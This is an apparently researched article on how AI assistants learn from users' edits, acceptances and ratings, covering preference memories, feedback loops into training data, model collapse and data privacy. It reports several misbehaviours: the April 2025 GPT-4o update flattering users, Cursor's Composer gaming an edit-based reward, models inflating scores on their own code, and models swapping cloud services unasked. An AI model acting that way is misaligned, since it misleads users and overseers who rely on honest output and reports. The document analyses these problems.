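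Gröner and Chiou (2026) tried to learn from people's edits in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*. Thirty participants each revised ten summaries for either young children or busy managers. One group received summaries without personalisation. For the second, the prompt included up to five earlier drafts and the participant's edits. For the third, the model kept a list of inferred preferences and updated it after each edit.

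When GPT-4o played the user, both forms of learning had reduced editing after a single example. With human users, including earlier edits in the prompt brought no significant improvement. The list of preferences reduced editing, but all eight people in that group seemed to be just cutting sentences, and the researchers suspected fatigue. They concluded that inferring preferences brought no benefit.

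The simulated user was easier to learn from than people were because it rewrote more, and more consistently. Its edited summaries for children averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for those edited by people. In one case, the model correctly recorded that a participant had shortened the summary but not the lengths before and after, and its later summaries were no shorter.

The study was small and tested simplified methods without CIPHER's search for similar contexts. The researchers also excluded 34 of the 64 people who finished, including 16 who hadn't changed the first summary. The results are a good reason to doubt that the large reductions in editing with GPT-4 would carry over to people, but with these limits they don't show that CIPHER itself fails.

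People's preferences are easier to infer when they give reasons, but an edit comes without a written reason. In *FrankenReport* (2026), participants ranked drafts of research reports and explained their choices. A model's summary of these explanations predicted each person's later choices far better than always guessing the most common choice.

### One deleted greeting

Suppose an assistant drafts a reply that opens with "Dear Dr Lee, I hope you are well", and the user deletes the whole opening. The user may want shorter emails, prefer an informal tone, omit greetings within a thread or dislike the phrase "I hope you are well". The log is the same in each case. Later drafts could separate these explanations:

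| Opening of a later draft | Wants brevity | Wants informality | Omits greetings in threads | Dislikes the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New thread: "Dear Dr Lee, I hope you are well" | Deletes it | Changes it to "Hi Anna" | Keeps it | Keeps only "Dear Dr Lee" |
| Reply: "Dear Dr Lee, Thank you for the report" | Cuts it to "Thanks" | Changes it to "Hi Anna, thanks for the report" | Deletes "Dear Dr Lee" | Keeps it |
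| Reply: "Hi Anna, Hope the move went well!" | Deletes it | Keeps it | Deletes "Hi Anna" | Probably keeps it |

The first two openings are the most useful tests because each explanation predicts a different edit. Suppose the four explanations start out equally likely, and the user leaves the opening of the new thread unchanged. If the chance of this is 90% under the thread explanation (the user omits greetings only in threads) and 10% under each of the others, the probability of the thread explanation rises from 25% to 75% (0.9 ÷ 1.2). But if the user is often in a hurry and would leave the opening unchanged half the time under the other explanations, it rises only to about 38% (0.9 ÷ 2.4).

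An assistant that settles on an explanation too early may never get evidence that the explanation is wrong. Suppose it records "prefers emails without greetings" and stops writing greetings. A user who only disliked one phrase may type "Dear Dr Lee" back in, but if that small edit falls below CIPHER's threshold, CIPHER stores the wrong description again. A user in a hurry may send the email without a greeting, which looks like approval.

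Keeping several explanations for an edit open would help. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) describes a related approach, in which a model proposes a hypothesis about the user after each session and can revise it later. An assistant shouldn't infer a preference from some edits, such as a change to a meeting date. When a user edits an email, the assistant in *DoubleAgents* (2025) therefore learns only from changes to format and style, although it also learns from edits to its plans and actions.

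### Corrections as rules in coding tools

Several coding tools already store preferences, usually from what users say in chat. An instruction such as "Never delete my comments" is clearer than an edit that restores a deleted comment, but the tool still has to determine whether the rule applies to one file, one project or all the user's work.

Claude Code reads instructions that users write in a file, and writes its own notes based on their corrections. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, this "auto memory" is on by default, but users can turn it off. The notes go into the prompt at the start of each session, but the agent may not always follow them.

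When the preview of GitHub's Copilot Memory opened in January, it stored facts about a codebase. Copilot checked these facts against the current code before using them and deleted them after 28 days, according to GitHub (2026). In May, GitHub added personal preferences, such as commit style and tone, which users can review and delete (*Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users*, 2026). Later that month, GitHub changed the permission prompt to show whether a memory would be personal or visible to everyone working on the repository (GitHub, 2026).

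Labelling the scope of a preference can help keep it from being applied to the wrong projects. Cursor has described a feature in which a second model monitors conversations and extracts memories for the current project. In a forum post, *Rules vs. Memories and Global vs. Project*, one user complained that many project-specific memories were being applied everywhere. The user had approved the memories when asked, so approval at the time of storage hadn't prevented the error.

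A correct rule also has to change what the agent does. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this with corrections one person had given coding agents over about two months. They removed the person's preferences from 19 later tasks and checked how often six models still followed them.

| Help given to the agent | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| None | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
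| Only the relevant written rules | 54.0% |
| All the written rules | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with explicit conditions, and checks on the agent's work | 70.1% |

Agents broke nearly half the preferences even when the prompt included the relevant rules. Some repeated a rule in their plan and then failed to follow it. Zhou and colleagues' system, TellOnce, therefore turns corrections into rules with a stated scope and, where possible, checks the agent's work against them. If the meaning of a correction remains unclear, the rule stays inactive. In larger tests, agents using TellOnce broke fewer preferences than those using the other memory systems, but those tests used simulated users.

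### Readable preferences and wrong guesses

A wrong description of a user's preferences, like a wrong lesson learned through fine-tuning, can affect every similar draft until someone notices. But a user can find a written description such as "never greets people" in a settings page and delete it. *TellOnce*'s results suggest that deleting one won't always change much, since agents often ignore written rules.

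Users may also correct a description wrongly, so an assistant shouldn't treat a user's account of their own habits as certain to be right. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to choose between situations in which they would want help with a draft. People ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it didn't predict their choices. A system based on their stated preferences predicted 57.7% of choices, and one based on their behaviour predicted 61.3%. The gap is small, and the study was about when people want help, not how they like to write.

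The user's later behaviour can correct some errors without the user having to read anything. *Promptile* (2026), a system for reusing parts of prompts, gives a stored preference less priority in situations where the user often rejects or removes it. It also keeps the user's revised wording. Deleting memories after a fixed time also removes wrong guesses, but the assistant then has to relearn the correct ones.

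*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes a system that stores each rule with its date, its scope and the review comment behind it, so a team can check whether the comment justifies the rule's scope. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that keeping a rule doesn't show that it improves later work, and that showing improvement requires testing on new tasks.

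Mistral avoids such guesses by limiting its assistant's memory to what users have said in their prompts. The user who deleted the greeting would then have to explain why, or keep deleting it. An assistant that infers preferences could start with the narrowest rule that fits, such as leaving "I hope you are well" out of replies to Dr Lee, and broaden it only when later edits support that. The user may have to make a few more deletions this way, but is less likely to send a stranger an email with no greeting.

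## When suggestions shape the text and code that models later learn from

A wrong guess about one user's greetings mostly affects that user's own emails. But people also publish text and code that contain accepted suggestions, and companies train later models on public web pages and repositories. The loop has four steps:

1. A model suggests a phrase or a few lines of code.
2. A user accepts the suggestion, with or without edits.
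3. The user publishes the result, in which nothing distinguishes the words the user typed from those the assistant supplied.
4. A company trains a new model on the result as if a person had written all of it, and the new model makes suggestions to other users.

GitHub has a shorter version of this loop, because it trains its models directly on Copilot outputs that users accepted.

The loop can shift people's choices towards what the assistant suggests, reduce the variety of what they write, and pass accepted mistakes on to later models. A shift in choices doesn't always reduce variety. If 80% of people end their emails with "Best wishes" and 20% with "Kind regards", and suggestions reverse these proportions, many people have changed their sign-off but the emails are as varied as before.

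### One phrase over three rounds

Suppose "Kind regards" and "Best wishes" are equally good, and people use each half the time. An assistant always suggests "Kind regards", and 30% of those who would have written "Best wishes" accept it. The company then trains a new model on the resulting emails, and the process repeats.

| Round | Would have written "Kind regards" | Write it after the suggestion | Chance that two writers differ |
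|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 65% | 46% |
| 2 | 65% | 75.5% | 37% |
| 3 | 75.5% | 82.9% | 28% |

After *n* rounds the share is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7ⁿ, which passes 98% in the tenth round. The emails have not improved. But if everyone who would have written "Kind regards" anyway also accepts the suggestion, the acceptance rate rises from 65% to 83% over the first three rounds, and the company may conclude that its model has improved.

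The most important assumption is that people pick up habits from the text around them, so writers in each round start with the previous round's proportions. If their habits stayed at 50%, the share would stay at 65% however often the company retrained the model. If half the writers in each round kept the original habits and the other half followed the latest emails, the share would level off at about 73%.

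The example also assumes that the assistant suggests only one of the two phrases. If it suggested each phrase as often as people use it, and people switched equally readily in both directions, the switches would cancel out on average. Smart Compose shows only its top-ranked continuation, so it is closer to the example. When the two phrases are equally common, a tiny difference can determine which one a model ranks first. Retraining then makes that accidental ranking permanent, because the new data contain more of the phrase the old model suggested.

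In some tasks, people may plausibly change their answer about 30% of the time when an AI disagrees. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer 32.7% of the time. People may be less willing than this to change a sentence they care about, and more willing to change the end of an email.

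### Experiments on writers

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known test of whether suggestions change people's choices, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote without help. The other two received suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue for social media in one group and against it in the other. Another 500 people then labelled the opinion in each sentence.

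People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the unassisted group to argue for its view, whether that view was that social media is good or that it is bad. On average, they still wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions, and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant.

Haste explains part of the effect. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), the assistant shifted the opinions people wrote by 0.38 if they finished in under 160 seconds, but still by 0.20 if they took four to six minutes. It also shifted their answers to a survey afterwards, in which 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the unassisted group.

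Jakesch and colleagues chose a strongly biased assistant to find out what was possible, so the size of the effect doesn't apply to ordinary autocomplete. But few participants noticed the bias. Even among those who disagreed with the assistant, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

Some of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, ran two more experiments with 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, suggestions in favour of standardised testing moved people's opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

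The second experiment recorded people's opinions weeks beforehand and covered four other topics, including the death penalty and fracking. Opinions again moved towards those the assistant's suggestions favoured, and warning people about the bias didn't reduce the shift. The experiments measured only short-term changes, so they don't show whether people's habits change for long enough to affect the text that models later learn from.

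An assistant can also influence people when nobody has told it what to favour. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to email their boss asking for leave. Some wrote alone, and others received short suggestions from GPT-4o. When people wrote about their favourite festival, the assistant always suggested Christmas first.

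With suggestions, Indian and American writers' texts became more alike, and their average similarity rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. A program trained to tell the two groups apart was right 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the emails alone, which had no national dish or festival to reveal the writer's nationality, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. The suggestions moved Indian writing towards American writing more than the reverse.

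Indians writing about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. With suggestions, they wrote more about family gatherings, gifts and joy. A model trained on the essays written with suggestions would learn less about Diwali, even though nothing in them was false.

The participants accepted only 12.3% of the suggestions, yet accepted text made up 53% of the average Indian essay and 42% of the average American one. The rate was low partly because the assistant offered suggestions at almost every pause, and people kept typing without accepting most of them. A finished document can therefore contain a lot of AI text even when the acceptance rate is low.

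### How much new text and code comes from AI

The loop matters only if accepted suggestions make up a noticeable share of later models' training data. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran AI detectors on 5.1 million web pages and corrected the results for the detectors' known errors. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) gathers several estimates for code.

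| Measure | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Public web pages with AI-written or AI-edited text | 24% | August 2026 |
| Python functions by US contributors on GitHub | 29–30% | End of 2024 |
| New code at Google | More than 25% | October 2024 |
| Code at Anthropic, according to its chief executive | 70–90% | September 2025 |

The GitHub estimate is from *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), which used a classifier to identify AI-written functions in 80 million commits by 200,000 developers. The figures for code are old, and the AI-written share has probably grown since. On the web, the AI-written share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

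These figures don't measure the share of AI text in a model's training data. A page counts towards the 24% even if a person wrote it and AI only edited it. Most code at Google and Anthropic is private. Companies also choose which pages to use, and one that prefers the most connected sites would collect less AI text. Visokay and colleagues found it on 27.5% of pages from the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, and 11.6% from the most connected. The figures also combine accepted suggestions with whole articles that a chatbot wrote and perhaps nobody read.

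### What has changed in public code

The clearest change so far is in naming style. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *code_transformed*, studied 22,074 GitHub repositories linked to scientific papers. Between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, the share of Python function names in "snake case", which joins words with underscores as in `max_length`, rose from 40.7% to 49.8%. The language models they tested also use snake case more than people do. But some naming trends began before these models became common, and Xu and colleagues think the models probably sped them up.

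Naming styles have also become less varied across projects. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (Tamura and Tsugawa, 2026) describes each project's naming style with 27 numbers, such as the average length of its function names. The average distance between two Python projects was 19.7% smaller for those created in the third quarter of 2025 than for those created in early 2023. Naming in the other five languages studied also became more uniform in recent years, though at different times.

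Tamura and Tsugawa also compared new projects whose commit messages mentioned an AI tool with projects whose messages didn't. In Python, where snake case is the usual style, the first group used it for 80.2% of function names and the second for 73.2%. In Java, where camel case (`maxLength`) is the usual style, the first group also used it more (85.6% against 77.8%). The projects that mentioned AI therefore used each language's usual style more often, as one would expect if assistants suggest the most likely option.

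The comparison can't show that AI caused the difference, because people who mention AI in their commit messages may have other habits in common, and many people use it without saying so. Uniform names also make it easier for programmers to read one another's code. Local habits survived in five of the six languages, where projects by people who had worked together still resembled each other more than projects by strangers did.

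A narrower choice of software libraries could do more harm than a narrower choice of names. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found that models consistently favour certain libraries and may overlook newer ones that suit the task better. If models rarely suggest a new library, programmers will publish less code that uses it, and the next model will have few examples to learn from. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that models sometimes replace one cloud service with another in existing code without being asked.

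These tests were run on models, so they don't show that the libraries used in public repositories have changed. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* also cites early evidence against the worry, from research in which coding agents working in real projects used a more diverse set of libraries.

Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched public GitHub for files credited to an AI tool, mostly ChatGPT. An automated checker found 4,241 security weaknesses in 7,703 files, though it found none in 87.9% of the code. Faulty AI code is therefore entering the public code that later models learn from, but the count doesn't show that public code as a whole is becoming less secure.

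People also repair some of the faults. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) describes a weakness that Copilot introduced into hysteria2, a popular project, and that could have let an attacker run commands. A later commit, also written with Copilot's help, removed it. A model trained on a copy of the project from before that commit would still learn the fault.

### Does training on model output make models worse?

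Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues argued in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024) that careless training on model output causes irreversible damage, which they called model collapse. At first, a model loses rare words, facts and styles. After many rounds of training, its output may bear little resemblance to the original data.

Chance alone can cause the first stage. Suppose a phrase appears on average once in every 10,000 sentences, and a company trains its next model only on 10,000 sentences that the current one generated. There is a 37% chance that the phrase appears in none of them. If so, the next model has no example of it to learn from, and in the simplest version of the theory the phrase never comes back. Limits on what a model can represent and flaws in the training method add errors too.

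Shumailov and colleagues started with a small language model and a set of Wikipedia articles, then trained each new version on text that the previous version had written. When they kept none of the original articles in the training data, later versions became clearly worse at predicting real text and produced strange sentences that the first version would never have written. Performance fell only slightly when they kept a random 10% of the originals in every round.

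Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) made the main reply in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objecting that earlier experiments threw away the old data in each round, whereas real training sets grow. They trained a series of small language models on short children's stories. Errors grew from round to round when each model's stories replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones.

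They also proved a version of this for a much simpler model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If new data replace the old, every round adds the same amount of error, so ten rounds produce ten times the error of one. If the data accumulate, round *i* adds only about 1/*i*² as much, because the new data are a shrinking part of the total. The total error, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never exceeds about 1.64 times the error of one round, however many rounds there are.

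In a test on pictures of faces, however, accumulating data slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and the later models stopped producing details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on accumulated data can still be worse than one trained on the real data alone. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation works under standard statistical assumptions, but also constructs artificial cases that break those assumptions and in which models collapse very quickly.

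The two sides disagree less than their titles imply. Researchers use at least eight definitions of model collapse, according to *Position* (2025). Shumailov and colleagues emphasise the loss of rare material, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the average error keeps growing. A model can stop including glasses in its pictures, or worship in its descriptions of Diwali, without its average error rising much.

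A general breakdown of models looks unlikely, because companies have no reason to throw away their old human data and models have continued to improve while AI text spread across the web. A gradual loss of unusual material is more plausible, especially for recent subjects. Old human text can preserve older ways of writing, but it contains nothing about a library released this year, and programmers may write most of the first code for that library with an assistant.

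### Whether acceptance filters out the harm

Most experiments on model collapse train models on everything an earlier model produced. In the loop described here, users reject many suggestions and edit others, so people add information in every round. It seems reasonable to hope that this keeps later models from collapsing.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analysed what happens when users pick their favourite of several outputs and the next model trains only on the chosen outputs. They proved that this has the same effect as training the model on a reward for pleasing users, even though nobody calculates a reward. The average reward rises towards the highest level available at the start, and outputs with lower rewards disappear.

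A small example shows the cost. A model writes in style A or style B, and users see two drafts at a time. When the styles differ, users pick A 60% of the time. If *a* is the current share of A, its share in the next round is

*a*² + 2*a*(1 − *a*) × 0.6

The first term covers pairs in which both drafts are in style A, and the second covers mixed pairs. Starting from 50%, style A's share is 55% after one round, 65% after three and 89% after ten. Users would still choose B in 40% of direct comparisons, but after ten rounds only 11% of drafts are in that style. Selection removed most of the variety even though users sincerely preferred the drafts they chose. Because users see both options here, the shares would stay at 50% if users liked both styles equally, unlike the shares of the two email endings.

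Users' preferences may also change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) added the assumption that users gradually come to like what the model shows them, as the experiments on opinions suggest they might. Under this assumption, any option with a large enough early lead takes over completely, whatever its merits, if there is no outside data. If each round includes enough data from a fixed outside source, such as human writing, the system settles at the same mixture wherever it started.

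*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) argues that variety can survive if several different preferences guide the selection of training data, and that adding real data is only a partial remedy. A company that averages all its users' acceptances together would lose this protection, because the majority's preferences would count most.

For errors, it matters more whether anyone checks the code before it enters the training data. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) repeatedly trained small code models on programs the models had written. They compared no review, fixed outside checks such as whether the code compiles, and review by the model itself. In every case, the models ended up worse at programming than they started. The outside checks kept the code runnable and sometimes slowed the decline. In the clearest failure of self-review, the model gave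 its own code higher and higher scores while less of the code was correct.

Song and colleagues describe review as a weight on each program. If a model writes program *c* with probability *p*(*c*) and a reviewer accepts it with probability *r*(*c*), the program's share of the next training set is proportional to *p*(*c*) × *r*(*c*). A reviewer who accepts everything gives every program the same weight, so the shares are the same as they would be without review.

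The same reasoning applies to a user who presses Tab without reading. In the earlier example of users who checked one suggestion in five, the suggestions they accepted were only slightly better than the model's output overall. Checking so few suggestions slows the spread of errors but doesn't stop it. Real users have some advantages over the checks in this experiment, since they run the code, fix faults later and write new code of their own.

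Acceptance, like Cursor's live feedback, works best as a filter for mistakes that users can see. It works much less well against the other two effects, a shift towards the assistant's phrasing and a loss of variety. It can't filter out the shift, because each acceptance is part of it, and it can reduce variety even when users choose carefully.

An assistant's log records which characters came from a suggestion, so a company that trains on its users' text could give those characters less weight or leave them out. Text on a public web page comes without that record, so anyone who collects it has to rely on detectors that make mistakes.

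## What edits and acceptances show that chat ratings do not

Chatbots such as ChatGPT collect chat ratings, in which a user gives a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or chooses between two answers. Users give these ratings to express an opinion of a reply, whereas they accept and edit suggestions in the course of their own work.

### How the two kinds of feedback differ

| | Chat ratings | Acceptances and edits |
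|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost of a wrong answer | Anyone who acts on the answer, but a careless rating costs the rater nothing | The user, and anyone else who relies on the text or code |
| Extra effort | A click, with little benefit to the user | None beyond the work itself |
| Share of users who give it | Very small | Almost everyone who uses suggestions |
| Locates the fault | No, unless the user adds a comment | Edits usually do, acceptances and rejections don't |
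| Supplies a better version | No, though a choice shows which of two answers is better | Edits often do |
| Delay | Usually seconds or minutes | Seconds for an acceptance, up to hours for an edit, weeks for a revert |
| Effect of flattery or a confident tone | Can raise ratings easily | Weaker if the user tests the result, but strong if nobody checks |

Few people rate chat answers. *UXBench* (2026) sampled 40,000 chat sessions in which users clicked "dislike" only 65 times, a rate of 0.16%. It also flagged 4,773 rephrased requests and 10,337 repeated ones. *Scalable User Feedback via Implicit Sentiment in Developer Prompts* (2025) found a similar pattern among 372 programmers who used Google's internal chat assistant for nine weeks. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down far less often than they expressed an opinion in a follow-up message. By comparison, the average programmer in the 2022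 Copilot survey accepted 504 suggestions in four weeks.

A large service can still collect plenty of ratings. At the rate in *UXBench*, ten million sessions a day would produce about 16,000 dislikes. A bigger problem is that the few people who rate responses may have different tastes from those who don't.

Ratings have a clearer meaning than most behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trains a chatbot to earn "Love" reactions, a heart that users can add to a reply. These reactions are rare, but the researchers chose them because they are clearly positive and correlate with whether people keep using the product. A repeated request is harder to interpret because the user may be unhappy with the first answer or just want another version.

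Even explicit complaints in chat messages are hard to count. Annotators for *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found 227 pieces of feedback in 74 conversations, while an earlier team had found 107 in nearly the same set. The paper concludes that such feedback helps researchers understand users but is noisy as a training signal.

Edits are more useful than chat ratings for finding out what was wrong. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* explains that an overall quality score gives little insight into which parts of a medical note clinicians change. Comparing the draft with the final note shows what they changed, but not always why.

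An edit can also teach a model wording that it would almost never have produced itself. Misra and colleagues point out that in ordinary preference data, the model usually writes both responses. In a pair made from an edit, the user writes the preferred one.

### When ratings and behaviour disagree

Suppose a user gives a thumbs-up to a draft report and then rewrites half of it. The rating may be sincere, because a draft can be a good start and still need a lot of work. But a company that trained only on the rating would reward the half the user replaced. If it instead used only the amount of editing, it would penalise a draft that may have saved the user an hour.

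Clinicians often give a milder version of this mixed verdict. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, they assessed 494 notes that an AI had drafted from their conversations with patients. They rated 86.6% of the notes favourably for accuracy and 90.3% for tone, but said that only 21.1% needed no editing. So at least 324 notes, about two-thirds, were rated favourably for accuracy and still needed changes. Most of the changes were small, and the clinicians said that only 7.9% of the notes needed editing in more than half of the text.

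Ratings and use can also diverge when the raters don't have to send the text. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. Raters often considered the drafts as good as clinicians' own replies, or better. In live pilots, however, clinicians made little use of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of them before sending. Most of the studies used simulated or anonymised messages, so the gap may be partly because real messages are harder to answer.

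The amount of rewriting depends on who does it, as with the professional writers' edits. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in 960 AI-drafted notes, but individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. If someone rewrites everything, their thumbs-up may therefore be a better guide to the draft's quality than their edits.

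Suppose a programmer dislikes a suggested function because it is clumsy and hard to read, but keeps it because it works. The acceptance correctly records that keeping the function was better than writing a new one, and a thumbs-down would correctly record the dislike. The log of acceptances would count the function as a success for as long as it stayed in the file, so a model trained on that log would learn to write other clumsy functions. A model trained on the rating alone might learn to avoid a solution that worked.

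A third user, a beginner, asks for code to store passwords and accepts it without being able to tell whether it is secure. The acceptance shows that the beginner wanted to use the code, and a thumbs-up would show that they were pleased with it, but neither is evidence that the code is secure. Confident comments in the code could make both responses more likely. Later edits may reveal that the code crashes, but probably not that it is insecure, so the company would need a security test or an expert's review to find out.

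### Copilot Arena

The programmer who kept the clumsy function might have picked a cleaner one if the editor had offered both. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected such choices with a free VS Code extension that shows two completions from different models, one above the other. The user presses Tab to accept the top one or Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, or keeps typing. Each acceptance counts as a vote for the model that wrote the completion.

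The extension shows the two completions in random order, so neither model benefits from being on top. It also waits until both are ready, so that users don't simply choose the faster model. Users took a median of seven seconds to vote, which suggests that many read both options.

Over three months, 1,642 users of the extension cast 11,604 votes on ten models. The extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions in that time, roughly 390 for every vote, so acceptances aren't always plentiful. Slow responses were probably one reason there were so few votes, because users voted less often the longer they waited.

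Chi and colleagues turned the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength β. The probability that users prefer model *i* to model *j* is

*p* = e^β*ᵢ* / (e^β*ᵢ* + e^β*ⱼ*)

Two equally strong models each win half the time, and a model whose strength is 0.4 higher wins about 60% of the time. The method finds the strengths that best fit all the votes.

They then compared their ranking with others, using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

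| Compared with | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, coding questions | 0.62 |
| Chatbot Arena, all questions | 0.48 |
| Three coding and general benchmarks | −0.15 to 0.10 |

Chatbot Arena is a website where people ask two models a question and vote for the better answer. Its votes correlated moderately with choices in the editor, while the benchmark scores hardly correlated with them. Smaller models in particular tended to do better on benchmarks than with programmers. But with at most ten models in each comparison, even a correlation of 0.62 falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

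The tasks may explain much of the difference between the two sets of votes. Every request in Copilot Arena comes with existing code, and most require the model to fill a gap in the middle of it. Only 40% of the coding questions in Chatbot Arena include any code, and 2.6% involve filling a gap. The type of task clearly affects how people vote. When Chi and colleagues compared work on websites and servers with algorithm problems, 28 of 90 win rates between pairs of models differed substantially, whereas only six did when they compared Python with other languages.

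The study therefore shows that rankings from chat may not carry over to work in an editor, but it does not show that an acceptance is a more accurate judgement than a chat vote. It also leaves out every case where users rejected both completions, so a model can win with a bad completion if the other is worse. Users vote before they have used the code for long, so they may later delete the completion they chose. Chi and colleagues suggest that future work measure whether the chosen code persists.

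### Thumbs-up votes and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to the several rewards used in training. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

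Adding a reward based on users' votes can make a flattering answer score higher than a frank one. For example, the main reward might give the frank answer 1.0 and the flattering one 0.8, while the vote reward gives them 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight on users' votes | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Training would favour the frank answer at the lower weight and the flattering answer at the higher weight, even though nobody's opinion of either answer had changed.

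The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, so the votes may not have been the only cause. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. It hasn't published a test that removes the votes and leaves everything else the same, so how much they contributed is unknown.

OpenAI's checks before the release also relied partly on users' approval. The company gave the update to a small group of users and compared their votes, choices between answers and usage patterns with those for the existing model, and the results looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. If a model learns to please people in the short term, a test that measures short-term approval is unlikely to reveal the problem. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused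 too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

Edits would have caught some of this. A user who has to send a drafted email will probably delete a sentence praising their brilliant idea, and praising a programmer doesn't make their code run better. However, a user who is furious with a colleague may send an angry draft unchanged, and the log would count it as a complete success. The usage patterns in OpenAI's test also recorded behaviour, but they didn't expose the problem. Jackson and colleagues found that Cursor's Composer gamed a reward based partly on its edits, so rewards based on users' behaviour rather than their stated opinions aren't necessarily safe.

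### What only ratings can record

Many useful answers give the user nothing to edit. If someone asks a chatbot what an error message means, reads the explanation and closes the window, they may have understood it or given up. A rating can distinguish the two. Copilot Arena misses such answers because it collects only code completions, while people also ask Chatbot Arena's models to explain code or suggest commands.

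Refusals are similar. They leave the user no draft to correct, so a thumbs-down may be the only sign that the user found the refusal unreasonable. The company can use it to choose which conversations to review, but it doesn't show that the refusal was wrong, since people also dislike being refused for good reasons.

Ratings can also separate qualities that an edit mixes together. The clinicians who assessed the 494 notes scored accuracy, thoroughness and tone separately, whereas an edit distance combines changes to all three. If a coding agent writes good code but explains it condescendingly, the user has no reason to edit the code, so only a rating or a comment would record the complaint.

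### Consent and private data

A company can store a thumbs-up without the conversation, though it would learn little from the rating alone. An edit is useful for training only if the company also has the text, which may be private code or confidential email. Research on acceptances sometimes needs less data. Copilot Arena's ranking, for example, needs only the two models' names and the user's choice, so users could restrict access to their code and still vote. Chi and colleagues published only a small set of code examples, after two of them had checked it for sensitive information.

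GitHub says that unless users of Copilot's individual plans opt out, it can train on the suggestions they accept or modify, the code around the cursor, comments, file names, the repository's structure, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company says it doesn't train on private repositories "at rest", meaning their stored contents, but it can use private code that Copilot processes while someone is working.

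GitHub may share these data with Microsoft and its other affiliates, but not with outside AI companies for their own training. Opting out stops only future collection, although users can separately ask GitHub to delete personal data. In the UK and the European Economic Area, GitHub's legal basis is "legitimate interest", which doesn't require consent but gives people a right to object.

Cursor doesn't train on customers' data when a setting called Privacy Mode is on. When it is off, the company may store code, prompts and editor actions and train its models on them, according to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, found the same clause in the version dated September 3, 2026. Cursor's *Privacy and data* says the setting is on by default for teams and explains how other users can switch it on.

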